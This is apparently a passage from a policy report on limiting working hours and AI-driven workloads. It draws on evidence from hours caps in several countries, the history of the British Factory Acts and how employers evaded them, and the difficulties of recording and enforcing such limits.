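The fixed cost of employing each worker also affects whether a shorter week leads to hiring. Suppose a worker earns $880 for a 44-hour week and costs her employer another $250 a week in insurance, training and equipment, however long she works. Each hour of her time costs $25.68. If the law cuts the week to 40 hours at the same salary, each hour from a new recruit will cost $28.25, while an hour of overtime from existing staff, at a 25% premium, will cost $27.50. Overtime is therefore cheaper than hiring, but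 since both cost more than $25.68, the employer may leave some of the work undone. When American factories added overtime instead of workers in the 1990s, some observers blamed the rising cost of benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Longer Overtime Hours*.

Goff concludes from his payroll records that employers also can't easily move hours from one worker to another. Someone out of work can rarely take over the last six hours of an experienced toolmaker's week. Goff roughly estimates that the American overtime rule creates about 700,000 jobs, equal to less than 1% of the country's 82 million hourly workers.

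These findings make hours limits a failure only if they were promoted as a way to create jobs. Burdin and colleagues found no change in total employment at the Japanese workplaces, and Lee found no significant change in Korea. Most people bound by those caps worked a shorter week for about the same pay, and their employers did not visibly cut staff. A campaign to limit AI-driven workloads would do better to promise those results than new jobs.

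### Output

Whether a shorter week reduces output depends on how long the week was before. The economist John Pencavel showed this in a 2014 study of British munitions workers, most of them women. He used records of their hours and output that government investigators had made during the First World War. Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. After that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56.

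On those figures, a cap that cut a 70-hour week to 56 would have given workers 14 more hours off with almost no loss to the war effort. A cap that cut 48 hours to 40 would have reduced output by a sixth unless people worked faster. Asai and colleagues note that studies of paramedics and call center staff found a similar pattern, with output rising steadily at first and then flattening as hours increased. The turning point must vary with the work, and it could come well before 49 hours for someone who checks AI output for subtle mistakes all day. An employer can find out by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in the second and seventh hours of the day.

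At the Portuguese firms, output fell by less than hours did, so output per hour rose. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers measured output by its value. A firm that raised its prices to cover more expensive labor would look more productive without producing more. Batut and colleagues also estimate a small gain in output per hour, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

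Asai and colleagues found that firms that had agreed to shorter hours with their unions before the Portuguese law came in did much better than those the law forced to cut hours, raising productivity without losing jobs or output. The firms that signed early were not a random sample, because a firm that expects to cope is more likely to sign. The firms that held out also had growing demand for labor beforehand, so a cut in hours came at a worse time for them. Even so, the finding is a reason to let employers and unions negotiate working hours where they can, and to keep the statutory limit for those who won't.

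### Finding the figure

The effect of an hours limit depends more on how many people work above it, and by how much, than on the size of the legal cut. Italy's 1997 law made the largest of the five European cuts, taking eight hours off the standard week, but it affected fewer than a fifth of employees because most collective agreements had already set a week far shorter than 48 hours. France cut half as many hours and affected four-fifths of its workforce.

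The same check works for a workload limit. Suppose ten reviewers at a software company handle 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 32, 38 and 46 changes a week, 270 in total. Assume also that the changes are of similar size and any reviewer can check any of them.

| Weekly cap per reviewer | Reviewers above it | Reviews to move | Spare room among the others | New reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 230 | 0 |
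| 30 | 3 | 26 | 56 | 0 |
| 20 | 7 | 76 | 6 | 3.5 |

A cap of 50 would change nothing. A cap of 30 would relieve the three busiest people, and the company could comply by sharing out the queue, much as the large Korean firms shared out overtime. With a cap of 20, the company would have to find three and a half more reviewers or leave 70 changes a week unchecked. A cap of 20 might still be right if a person can properly check only that many, as with the reviewer in the earlier example who needed two hours for each change. But whoever proposes it should say who will pay for the extra staff.

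When the law sets hours well below what people now work, employers look for other ways to adjust. Many French workers were still on 40 hours after the 1982 law set the standard at 39. In Japan, some men worked unpaid overtime in place of paid overtime. Portuguese firms hired fewer people. Where the law sets an overtime premium, employers can also pay it and keep the longer hours. Goff estimates that moving the American threshold from 40 hours to 35 would, in the short run, almost eliminate the cluster of paychecks that the law produces at the threshold. Presumably few employers want a week of about 35 hours, so most would pay the premium on the last five hours and perhaps recover the money through smaller pay rises later. He expects a larger effect from raising the premium, since double pay after 40 hours would shorten long weeks further, by about as much as time and a half already does.

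Starting near the upper end of current practice therefore seems sensible, because the people above the limit are the most tired and their last hours produce the least. In Japan about 8% of workers were above 47 hours in the year before the cap, and in Korea about a fifth of full-time men were above 52. A first limit on workload could reasonably cover similar proportions. But if nearly everyone in a department is overloaded, a limit that reaches only the top tenth will leave most of the harm in place.

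A government or employer can then lower the figure in stages. Portugal went from 44 hours to 42 and then to 40 over two years, and Korea extended its limit to successively smaller firms over three years. Staging gives people time to adjust and leaves some workplaces uncovered for a while, which allows a comparison. But Lee found that small Korean firms cut hours early, so the comparison may be skewed. It helps to collect figures on workload, pay and staffing before the announcement, since employers may start to adjust as soon as they hear about the limit.

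### Whether dearer people mean faster replacement

AI strengthens an old objection to all such limits. If a rule makes an hour of human work more expensive, employers have more reason to buy software to do the work instead. The Heritage Foundation's *Salaried Overtime Requirements*, an advocacy paper against extending American overtime pay, argues that labor-saving investment cancels out any new hiring that an overtime rule encourages. The general point that employers use less labor when it costs more is hard to dispute. IZA World of Labor's *Do labor costs affect companies' demand for labor?* reviews cases in which an outside event raised wages or payroll taxes, and concludes that employers responded to higher hourly costs by using fewer workers. The earlier model of firms racing to automate supports the same conclusion.

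The closest thing to a direct test comes from Portugal. According to *Working Hour Reform, Labor Demand and Productivity*, an earlier paper by Asai, workplaces in industries that rely heavily on machinery cut jobs after the move to 40 hours without losing sales. The 2024 study by Asai and colleagues reports some evidence that affected firms used their capital more intensively. Both findings fit the objection, but they come from the 1990s, when a firm that wanted to replace a clerk had to buy a machine or specialised software and wait for it to arrive. A manager with an AI subscription can try out a replacement in an afternoon, so employers may respond more strongly now than those results suggest.

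The size of the effect depends on how much the limit raises the cost of an hour of work. Portugal protected monthly pay when it cut hours, so each remaining hour cost 10% more. Japan's cap did not protect pay. In the workplaces that Burdin and colleagues studied, pay fell by 1.4% and hours by about 2%, so an hour of work cost only about 0.6% more. An employer is unlikely to redesign a department over an increase that small. The increase was much larger for people with the longest weeks. Kawaguchi and Ogawa estimate that pay per hour rose by about 1.5% for each hour that a worker had been above the cap. If Japanese firms do turn to AI because of the law, they will probably start with the tasks that used to keep those people late.

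How much a limit speeds up replacement also depends on how fast the software is getting cheaper. Suppose a task takes a person one hour at $20, and software that does it equally well costs $40 today. If the software's price halves every year, the employer will switch in a year. If a limit raises the human cost to $22, the switch comes about seven weeks earlier. If the software gets only 10% cheaper each year, the employer would switch after about six and a half years without the limit, and about eleven months sooner with it. Where AI is getting cheaper quickly, a moderate limit will therefore bring replacement forward only slightly, and workers will have lighter workloads until then.

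The objection is strongest where the price of software will settle close to that of a person. If a machine always does the task for $21, someone who costs $20 keeps the work and someone who costs $22 loses it for good. Customer support and routine translation might be like this, since people in poorer countries do them cheaply and the software still needs some supervision. For these jobs, a limit that lets monthly pay fall with hours or workload is safer than one that protects pay, though workers will like it less. A public subsidy can cover the difference, as France and Korea decided, but then taxpayers are paying for the limit, and its supporters should count that cost.

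## Closing the ways round a limit

A limit that makes people's time more expensive gives employers a reason to look for ways around it, some of them legal. In 1849, a mill owner who rearranged shifts to fit the wording of the statute was avoiding the law, while one who ran the engine through the dinner hour was breaking it. Inspectors can't prosecute lawful avoidance, so legislators have to rewrite the rule or accept the result. Breaches are already illegal, but better wording can make them much easier to spot.

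### The relay system

By 1848 British law limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours of work a day, but those hours could fall anywhere between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. It set no limit for men, who relied on women and young people as helpers. Owners who wanted to run their machines for more than ten hours therefore staggered the helpers' hours in what they called relays.

A mill could run for twelve hours, not counting meals, with its women in six groups that each took a different two hours off. Five groups would always be at work, and no woman would exceed ten hours. But an inspector who found a woman at her loom at seven in the evening couldn't tell whether she had had her two hours off. Real schemes were more complicated. Marx describes mills with 12 to 14 groups whose members kept changing, and workers called in for half an hour at a time. According to *A History of Factory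 Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911), the manager of one of Manchester's largest mills told the inspector Leonard Horner that with relays "if there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all".

The workers were worse off even when nobody worked more than ten hours. In 1850 a correspondent told Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament, about a factory that employed 335 women and young people this way. It sent them out in any weather, and some lived two miles away, so they could do little with a free half hour.

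In 1844 Parliament meant to ban relays by counting all protected workers' hours from the time any child or young person started work in the morning, so that they would all finish together. The government's lawyers agreed that the law banned relays, but many magistrates, some of them mill owners, refused to convict. Marx tells of a cotton spinner named Eskrigge who asked an inspector to approve his relay plan and was refused. A few months later Eskrigge sat on the bench that acquitted another spinner of using the same plan, and then he introduced it in his own mill.

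The Home Secretary made matters worse in August 1848 by advising inspectors not to prosecute relays unless they had reason to suspect overwork. The English inspectors ignored him, but the Scottish one did not. The text of *Capital* at Bibliomania records that owners who obeyed the law complained that they couldn't compete with those who didn't, and that country mills were at a particular disadvantage because they couldn't find enough people to run relays. In 1850 a test case reached the Court of Exchequer. The judges suspected that Parliament had meant to ban relays, but held that its wording was too weak to do so and that the mill owners had therefore not broken the law.

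Later that year, Parliament responded by fixing the hours of the working day itself. Women and young people could work only from six to six, or from seven to seven, with an hour and a half off for meals, and had to stop at two on Saturdays. In exchange, the working week grew longer. Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act* reproduces the account of a factory inspector, R. W. Cooke-Taylor, who wrote that it rose from 58 hours to 60. Some campaigners called Ashley a traitor for accepting this. But the change was probably worth the two extra hours, because an inspector who found a woman at her loom after the permitted hours now needed no other evidence.

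The new law left out children. In July 1850, 257 mills were using 3,742 children to help the men after the women had gone home, and Parliament did not bring children under the same fixed day until 1853. A limit on AI-assisted work could leave a similar gap if it covered employees but not interns.

### Minutes at the edges of the day

With relays gone, some owners turned to plain cheating. An inspector quoted by Marx added up how a dishonest owner could do it. He started the engine a quarter of an hour early and stopped it a quarter of an hour late, and took ten minutes from breakfast and twenty from dinner. That made an hour a day from Monday to Friday, and another forty minutes on Saturday:

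5 × 60 + 40 = 340 minutes a week

Over fifty weeks this comes to about 283 hours, or 27 working days of ten and a half hours. The workers called it "nibbling and cribbling at meal-times". One owner told an inspector that ten extra minutes a day would be worth a thousand pounds a year to him, and the fines were small enough to leave a profit.

The 1844 act had tried to make such cases easy to prove by treating anyone present in a factory as employed there unless the owner could show otherwise. Hutchins and Harrison explain that owners got round this by posting a lookout. When an inspector came into view, somebody gave a signal, the engine stopped and the workers left. The inspector then had to prove that a named person had been working.

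Workers' committees wanted a law to stop the engines. A bill of 1853 would have shut off the power in every mill from half past five in the evening until six the next morning. Its sponsor, the MP John Cobbett, admitted that it would limit men's hours too. He had to withdraw it, and when he tried again in 1855 the Commons refused by eight votes to let him introduce a bill. Stopping the engines would have dealt with both relays and late finishes, because anyone in the street could hear whether a mill was running. But it would not have protected mealtimes, and it would have stopped the machines for men who wanted to work during those hours.

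### Managers in name only

Employers can use a gap in American overtime law just by changing a job title. They don't owe overtime pay to a worker who receives a fixed salary at or above a weekly threshold and whose main duties are executive, administrative or professional. Outsiders can check the salary requirements, but the duties requirement depends on what the worker does all day.

Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, looked for signs of abuse in online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018, when the threshold was $455 a week. Salaried posts with a managerial title made up 1.4% of jobs that paid just under $455 and 6.9% of jobs that paid $455 or slightly more, almost five times the share. They found no such jump among managers paid by the hour, who get overtime whatever their title, or in five states that set their own thresholds. The titles included "Assistant Bingo Manager",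 "Carpet Shampoo Manager" and, for a front desk clerk, "Director of First Impressions".

By one estimate, a firm saves about 13.5% of pay on each worker it gives a manager's title to avoid overtime. Staff turnover is 25% higher at firms that do this, but the extra turnover costs them only 4% to 5% of wages. The workers don't seem to gain later, because they are promoted no faster than similar people without the title. In a lawsuit against the Family Dollar chain, store managers said they worked 60 to 90 hours a week and spent five to ten of those hours managing. A court awarded 1,424 of them $35 million, or about $24,600 each.

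The pattern may have faded since then. *Measuring Overtime Exemption Status* (Rinz, 2026) used a language model to sort 23,854 job tasks into those that count towards the exemption and those that don't, and then examined job advertisements from 2025. If employers were still using managerial titles to avoid overtime pay, those titles should become more common just above the threshold, and the jobs should involve less managerial work. Rinz found no clear rise in the titles and no fall in managerial work. By then the threshold was $684 a week, or about $17 an hour for a 40-hour week, so there may have been fewer full-time jobs near it to relabel. He also used a different list of managerial titles from the earlier study, which he didn't set out to repeat exactly.

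Raising the salary threshold closes this gap for lower-paid workers, because employers can't use a job title to exempt anyone paid less than that. Rinz studied 19 increases in state thresholds. Salaried workers paid between the old and new thresholds became 7.8 percentage points less likely to hold a salaried job in that pay range a year later, and more of them moved to hourly pay, which requires employers to count their hours. But people who had been unemployed before an increase became 2.8 percentage points more likely to be without a job afterwards. The federal threshold has hardly changed. A 2024 rule would have raised it to $1,128 a week by January 2025, but a judge struck the rule down, and in May 2026 the US Department of Labor (2026) formally restored the $684 threshold.

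Firms could evade a limit on output in the same way. If it covered "analysts" but not "leads", a firm could promote every analyst to lead a team of AI agents. The drafter should therefore define coverage by the work people do, and count only the supervision of people as management.

### Who is already outside the limit

Many of the workers in this report's examples have no overtime protection for employers to evade. In 1990 Congress told the Labor Department to let programmers, systems analysts and software engineers qualify for exemption from overtime pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer-Related Occupations Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2012). They must still meet conditions on duties and pay, according to the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #17E* (2024), but few software engineers earn too little to qualify.

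No American survey records who is exempt. The closest measure is the share of people paid by the hour, which can be calculated from two Bureau of Labor Statistics tables for 2025.

| Occupation group | Employees (millions) | Paid by the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 | 22% |
| Legal | 1.6 | 23% |
| Business and financial | 9.1 | 28% |
| Sales | 12.2 | 56% |
| Office and administrative | 15.8 | 67% |
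| All employees | 146.7 | 56% |

In the first three groups together, about three-quarters of employees are not paid by the hour. In sales and office work the figure is 38%. These figures overstate how many employees are exempt, because many salaried people are owed overtime. The Economic Policy Institute calculated in *Share of full-time salaried workers who are overtime-exempt* that only about 5% of salaried bank tellers were exempt under the $455 threshold. The figures also miss some exempt employees, since a programmer on a high hourly rate can be exempt.

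Whether the workers most exposed to AI are mostly exempt depends on how researchers measure exposure. Programmers came top in a ranking by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with AI covering 74.5% of their tasks, but customer service representatives (70.1%) and data entry staff (67.1%) were close behind, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) finds that computer jobs dominate the most exposed tenth of occupations in a ranking based on conversations with Claude, but that this tenth shifts towards office, sales and customer service work after reweighting for differences between the users of AI platforms. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, find more exposure in well-paid jobs that need more education.

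An American proposal to extend overtime rules to AI-driven work would have some effect at a call center but almost none at a software firm. Ending the overtime exemption for computer work would be simpler than creating a new limit, though employers could then offset the overtime pay by lowering new hires' base salaries, as they have done before.

AI may also bring some workers back under overtime law. The exemption for administrative staff requires them to use their own judgment on important matters. If a claims examiner has to accept whatever the software decides, her exemption becomes doubtful, as the law firm Honigman's note *Artificial intelligence could create wage and hour risks for the unwary* warns employers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boosts Chances White-Collar Jobs Are Eligible for Overtime* calls the amount of judgment required a gray area. In one case it cites, a New York judge held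 that a lawyer hired to review documents was not owed overtime, because even that work called for legal judgment. Employers could protect themselves by giving examiners real power to overrule the software, which would be a good result. But they could also grant that power only in the job description and discipline examiners who use it.

### Consent forms and contracts counted in days

Two European ways round the limit are legal. One is the British opt-out from the 48-hour average week, which needs only the worker's signature. An employer can hand a recruit the form along with the contract, and a recruit who wants the job has little reason to argue. The worker may cancel later, with between seven days' and three months' notice, but colleagues and managers will see who has done so.

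The European Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that a worker's consent to opt out of the working-time limit must be individual and explicit, so a reference in the contract to a collective agreement isn't enough. EU governments later proposed to cancel any opt-out signed within four weeks of starting a job and to cap the hours of people who had opted out. The European Parliament wanted to abolish the opt-out altogether, and talks collapsed in 2009 without any change to the law. The four-week rule is still a good idea for any limit that individuals may waive. A secret ballot of the whole team would be better, because nobody would have to refuse openly.

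France created its version in 2000, along with the 35-hour week. Managers and other staff who organize their own time can agree to a contract counted in days, normally up to 218 a year, and the usual daily and weekly maximum hours then don't apply to them. They keep the right to eleven hours' rest a night and a full day off each week, so the longest lawful week is:

6 days × 13 hours = 78 hours

French courts have partly closed this gap. Since 2011 they have struck down day contracts whose collective agreements don't provide for proper workload monitoring. When a court strikes down a contract, the 35-hour week applies again and the employee can claim unpaid overtime. That gives employers a strong motive to ask employees about their workload, or at least to keep a record that they asked.

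Day contracts fit AI-assisted work worryingly well because they count only the days worked. An analyst who starts her agents at breakfast and approves their last results at nine at night has worked one day. A limit for people on these contracts needs to count something within the day, such as the number of results awaiting their approval.

### Overtime that nobody records

The Japanese call unpaid extra hours *sabisu zangyo*, or "service overtime". The best-known case is Matsuri Takahashi, a young employee of the advertising company Dentsu who killed herself in December 2015. The company's agreement with its union allowed at most 70 hours of overtime a month. Her records showed 69.9 hours in October and 69.5 in November, but labor officials found that she had worked about 105 in a single month. A court fined Dentsu 500,000 yen, less than $5,000, in 2017.

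Recorded hours that cluster just below a limit are a warning sign. Real hours vary, so if many people in a department record 69 hours under a 70-hour limit and nobody records 71, someone is probably adjusting the numbers. The same check would work on a limit of 20 reviews a week.

In Korea, many salaries include a fixed sum for overtime, however many hours people work. The courts accept such contracts where hours are hard to count, but employers have also used them for ordinary office work. An employer who pays the same regardless of hours has no financial reason to record them accurately, and without accurate records it is hard to show that anyone has exceeded the 52-hour weekly limit. Requiring employers to list the overtime hours the fixed sum covers, and to pay for any beyond them, would restore the financial reason to keep accurate records.

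Workers sometimes falsify their own records. In the year after American hospitals limited junior doctors to 80 hours a week, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues asked interns in confidence about their hours. More than four in five reported at least one month that broke the new rules, although official reports showed far fewer violations. The doctors may have wanted to finish caring for a patient, or to avoid looking slow. They also had a reason to hide violations, because a hospital's penalty is the loss of its accreditation for training, which would damage the careers of the doctors who reported it. Penalties work better when they don't harm the people who can report violations.

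AI should make some unpaid work easier to detect, because prompts are timestamped. But a person who spends the evening supervising agents may not think of it as working, which makes the work easier to excuse.

### Contractors

Hours laws mostly protect employees, so an employer can escape them by hiring the same person as a contractor. An American employee on $30 an hour who works 50 hours in a week costs $1,650 with overtime, and about $1,776 with the employer's payroll taxes. A contractor on the same rate costs $1,500, because no overtime rule applies and the contractor pays the taxes.

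A firm may lawfully hire a real freelancer, who has several clients and her own way of working. Calling someone a freelancer while setting her hours and tasks is a breach in most countries, but she usually has to go to court to prove it. California reversed the burden of proof, first through a court decision in 2018 and then through a statute. The hirer must show that the worker is free from its control, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade. A software firm that hires a contractor to review code would struggle to show that the work lies outside its usual business.

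Exceptions have narrowed the rule. In 2020, California's voters exempted app-based drivers, and its legislators loosened the test for freelance writers, translators and graphic designers, whose work AI does particularly well.

### Prompts, agents and private accounts

Prompting during lunch or in the evening, which the Berkeley researchers saw at the technology company they studied, is today's version of nibbling, except that the workers often start it themselves. Someone who checks her agents for 15 minutes before breakfast, 10 at lunch and 20 at night works an extra 45 minutes a day, or 172 hours over 46 working weeks, which is more than four full working weeks. If she is exempt from overtime, none of this breaks American law. If she isn't, her employer must pay for work that it knows about and allows, even if nobody asked for it.

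In 2018 California's Supreme Court rejected employers' argument that a few minutes spent on regular tasks were too little to pay for. The case concerned Douglas Troester, a Starbucks supervisor who spent four to ten minutes a day locking up after he had clocked out, and who lost $102.67 over 17 months. Few people would sue over that sum alone, so small amounts of unpaid work usually become worth pursuing only when many workers join a case.

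A better remedy is for contracts to count any session outside the agreed day as a full hour, much as plumbers charge a minimum for a call-out. A five-minute prompt on each of three evenings would then use up three hours of a weekly cap. Where workers are entitled to eleven hours' rest, a prompt at ten at night should also delay the next day's start until at least nine. Either rule would give managers a reason to leave work until the next day, while still allowing an occasional late session for people who enjoy one.

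Agents that run overnight are lawful almost everywhere, and banning them would throw away useful work. What hurts people is the pile of results at eight in the morning with a meeting at nine. If three changes arrive overnight and each takes two hours to check, nobody can approve them all by nine without starting at three. So the limit should apply to the deadline:

earliest fair deadline = start of the working day + time needed to check the results

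With a nine o'clock start, that means three in the afternoon, or four with an hour for lunch. The software could also hold results back until the day begins. This would resemble Cobbett's plan to stop the mill engines, except that the software would keep running and only delivery would stop. As with the 1850 fix, a breach would be easy to spot, because anyone who sees an approval stamped 6:40 in the morning has found one without adding up the reviewer's week.

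Some parents would rather stop at three and work again after eight, which a six-to-six rule forbids. One way to allow this is to let each person choose a fixed pattern in writing and change it only every few months. Letting employers request changes from day to day would bring back the relay system.

Strict limits on when staff can use the company's AI system will push some people to use their own subscriptions at home. The company's logs won't show this work, but there are other signs, such as large pieces of finished work that arrive at nine on Monday with no drafts behind them. An employer that officially forbids private accounts but praises the Monday output is inviting a breach, and should be treated as knowing about the work. The case is different if the employer truly doesn't know, or if a worker does it to get ahead of colleagues. Employers can remove some of the reasons for using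 private accounts by supplying good tools at work and setting output norms that people can meet in paid hours. Workers who simply want to outdo their colleagues will keep going, and a rule can do little about that except stop the employer from raising everyone else's norm in response.

Firms can also outsource work above the limit. A company that limits each reviewer to 20 reviews might pass the twenty-first to a freelancer at a flat price, which is lawful if the freelancer is genuinely independent. To close this gap, the same minimum checking time has to apply to every change, whoever reviews it, and the company has to pay for that time.

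British minimum wage law has a method for setting such a price, although it applies to people paid by the piece who are not truly self-employed. The employer tests how many pieces an average worker completes in an hour, and must then pay:

price per piece = minimum hourly wage × 1.2 ÷ average pieces per hour

If the minimum wage were £12 an hour and an average reviewer checked two small changes an hour, the rate would have to be £7.20 per change. If better software doubled the average to four, the rate could fall to £3.60 without lowering the average reviewer's hourly pay. Both rates are a fifth higher than the average reviewer would need to earn the minimum, which protects people somewhat slower than average. This rule could not help the Bangladeshi designers who sell logos to clients abroad, since no British or American inspector sets their minimum wage, and a limit that made local reviewers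 expensive enough would send more work to people like them.

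## Recording work and enforcing a limit

Even a rule without loopholes needs someone to check that employers obey it, and Britain's first factory acts left this to people with little time or reason to do it. The act of 1802 limited apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours a day. It required each county's magistrates to appoint two visitors a year, who had no ties to the mills and could enter them at any time. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee learned in 1819 that magistrates had gradually stopped appointing visitors, that the visitors rarely reported, and that more and more owners failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the act, was one of the few owners who still registered.

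The act of 1819 extended the limit to all children in cotton mills but created no inspectors. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons that the act had led to two convictions by 1825. He blamed the lack of a clause letting magistrates compel witnesses to attend. A spinner who saw children working at nine in the evening would have had to volunteer to testify against his own employer. In the same debate, an opponent of regulation complained that workers could ruin an owner by suing for the penalties, but with two convictions in six years, few seem to have tried.

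### Four inspectors and 4,000 mills

The *Factories Act 1833* gave four government inspectors broad powers to enforce its limits on working hours. They could enter any working mill by day or night, question anyone on oath, and order the owner to keep a register of the children's hours. They could also demand records of any other work in the mill if they thought enforcement required it. They could act as judges and convict an owner based on what they had seen themselves, and only people convicted of forgery could appeal.

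There were about 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, or about 1,000 for each inspector. An inspector who visited one every working day would have needed more than three years to visit them all. The inspectors had assistants, but the act allowed the assistants into the schoolroom and the counting house, not the rooms where people were working. One inspector repeatedly asked the government to change this.

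The fines were low. An offence cost between £1 and £20, and an owner paid only one penalty a day for each kind of offence, however many children he overworked. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records the figures Lord Ashley gave in July 1838. English courts made 822 convictions between May 1836 and January 1837, with an average penalty of £2 5s, and 800 the next year, with an average of £1 10s. The mill owner who valued ten extra minutes a day at £1,000 a year could have paid that lower average on each of 300 working days, £450 in all, and kept more than half his gain. The inspector Leonard Horner warned ministers that owners who made this calculation would find it "far more profitable to disobey than to observe the act".

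Ashley also read out inspectors' reports of mill owners sitting as magistrates in factory cases. One had heard a case against his own sons, who rented the mill from him. Others had signed the age certificates for children in their own factories. Parents might have complained, but the act also fined parents whose children worked illegal hours.

*Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) shows that the inspectors owed their posts to political patrons, and that one workers' campaigner called them "a briefless lawyer" and "a broken down merchant", among other things. But they learned from the job. By 1840 they had taken control of which doctors could certify a child's age, and Horner drafted the act of 1844 that closed some of the gaps.

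### Whether prosecution worked

Historians disagree about how well the Factory Act prosecutions went. In 1984 A. E. Peacock published an article on the prosecutions from 1833 to 1855, describing them as successful in its title. Bartrip (1985) responded to it in *Success or failure?*, and Nardinelli (1985), in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*, suggested why they succeeded. Peacock (1985), in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, asked whether there was a hidden consensus. Godfrey (1999), in *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour*, found that the many studies of these cases had still not settled whether magistrates were fair.

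Whatever the courts did, a conviction rate says little about how many owners obeyed:

chance that a breach is punished = chance of discovery × chance of prosecution × chance of conviction

If inspectors find one breach in ten, prosecute half of those and win nine cases in ten, their conviction rate is 90%, but an owner who breaks the law has a 4.5% chance of being convicted. Inspectors can also raise the conviction rate by dropping doubtful cases, which makes breaking the law safer. In 1894 magistrates dismissed only 75 of 3,220 factory cases, according to Hansard. This suggests that inspectors prepared their cases well, but it doesn't show how many breaches they missed.

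A small number of prosecutions does not necessarily mean that owners ignored the law. *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism* (Tucker, 1988) describes a debate about this. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued that the state avoided treating factory owners as criminals, while Bartrip and Fenn replied that persuasion made better use of a few inspectors' time. Tucker tested this on Ontario, where three inspectors brought 35 charges in their first twelve years of enforcement. He concluded that persuasion failed there because inspectors accepted whatever was normal in a trade. One inspector went through a factory's twelve rooms in under half an hour, spoke to none of the workers and said he was satisfied.

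All but two of the 35 charges concerned women's and children's employment or hours in bakeries. Only one relied on the employer's general duty not to endanger workers. Inspectors seem to have prosecuted violations they could count, which suggests that rules against "excessive" workloads may be poorly enforced.

The effect on children's work is also disputed. Tuttle finds it fairly convincing that small fines and lax enforcement did little to deter employers, but notes that some scholars think the acts did shorten hours. You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, used age certificates and school registers from two large cotton businesses, and concluded that the early acts did not reduce children's factory work quickly or effectively. They also matched the children in these documents to the 1851 census and found that the census had missed a third of child factory workers,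 which made the mills' own paperwork the better record.

By the 1860s some breaches had become easy to prove. The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* reproduces a list of prosecutions from 1862, in which Mary Jones of Bridgend paid £1 for employing three young people after six in the evening, plus £1 in costs. The inspectorate dropped two further cases against her in return for payment of costs. Because the 1850 act had fixed the working day, proving that she had employed the three illegally took little more than establishing the time.

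### The duty to record hours

Modern hours laws often depend on records that employers do not want to keep. In Spain, the union federation CCOO sued Deutsche Bank's local subsidiary, whose software logged full-day absences but not hours worked. Spain's Supreme Court had held that employers had to record only overtime, but nobody can tell which hours are overtime without knowing when the ordinary day ended.

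In May 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU countries must require employers to have an "objective, reliable and accessible" system for measuring each worker's daily hours. The court reasoned that without one, workers would find it extremely hard to prove that they had worked too long. It considered colleagues' testimony a poor substitute because people may be afraid to give evidence against their employer. Governments could still decide the form of the system and make allowances for small firms.

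Spain had acted two months earlier. Since May 2019, its employers have had to record each worker's start and finish times, keep the records for four years, and show them to workers, their representatives and inspectors. But the maximum ordinary fine is €7,500 for a whole company, which repeats the mistake of 1833. A bill to require digital records and set fines per affected worker failed in parliament in September 2025, and the government then began work on a decree on digital records. Spain's labour force survey still finds millions of hours of unpaid overtime each week, so requiring employers to record hours evidently isn't enough to end it.

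In September 2022, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that existing safety law already obliged every employer to record working hours. It therefore rejected a works council's attempt to force its employer to introduce electronic time recording. A 2023 government draft would have set out the details of the duty, but it never became law. An employer that keeps no records normally risks a fine only if it defies an official order to start keeping them.

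In a second German case, a delivery driver claimed about €5,200 for 348 hours of overtime, saying that he had worked through his breaks. His employer's system recorded only when he started and finished, so it could not show whether he had taken breaks. The Federal Labour Court rejected most of the claim in May 2022, holding that the European ruling had not changed who must prove overtime in a dispute about pay.

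American law favors workers more on this point. In a 1946 case about a Michigan pottery, the Supreme Court decided that when an employer has not kept proper records, workers may rely on a reasonable estimate of their hours, which the employer must then disprove. This gives employers a reason to keep good records even without inspections.

Exact records change behavior, as the electronic truck logs described earlier did, but the pressure tends to move to whatever isn't recorded.

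### Inspectors, lawsuits and unions

The United States has roughly 600 to 700 federal wage investigators for about 165 million workers, or one for every 250,000. In 1835, by Ashley's figures, four inspectors covered 354,684 cotton workers, or about 89,000 each. The International Labour Organization's usual benchmark for rich countries is one inspector per 10,000 workers. If each American investigator finished a case every two weeks, the average workplace could expect a visit about once in 650 years. Investigators concentrate on complaints and on industries with bad records, so some employers are much more likely to be visited, but a typical office is very unlikely to be.

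Private lawsuits fill some of the gap. Americans who win an overtime case normally get their back pay, the same amount again, and their lawyers' fees. Similarly, under the 1833 act, whoever brought a complaint could receive half the fine, though they had to notify the owner within 14 days of the offence. But someone has to risk a job to start a case. Many American workers have also signed contracts that require them to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2018.

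Lawsuits would work less well for output norms. A clerk can calculate what she is owed for ten hours of unpaid overtime, but if she had to work a quarter harder in the same hours, she has lost no wages. A law could let her claim a fixed sum, such as a day's pay for each week above the limit. This would be simple to calculate, but it would tempt some workers to delay reporting violations so they could collect more.

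Unions are usually the first to learn that a limit has been broken. Ontario's government arranged for workers to send complaints through their unions, so that an inspector could act without the worker's name. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that American safety inspectors were more likely to visit unionized workplaces and inspected them more thoroughly. In New South Wales, some union officials will be able to inspect workload software if the new law takes full effect. But only about 6% of American private sector workers belong to a union, and a union can trade away a workload complaint for something its members want more.

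In China, where all three are weak, many technology companies have run a "996" schedule despite a labor law that sets an eight-hour day and allows no more than 36 hours of overtime a month. The schedule is 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. With two hours of breaks a day, that is a 60-hour week, or about 87 hours of overtime a month.

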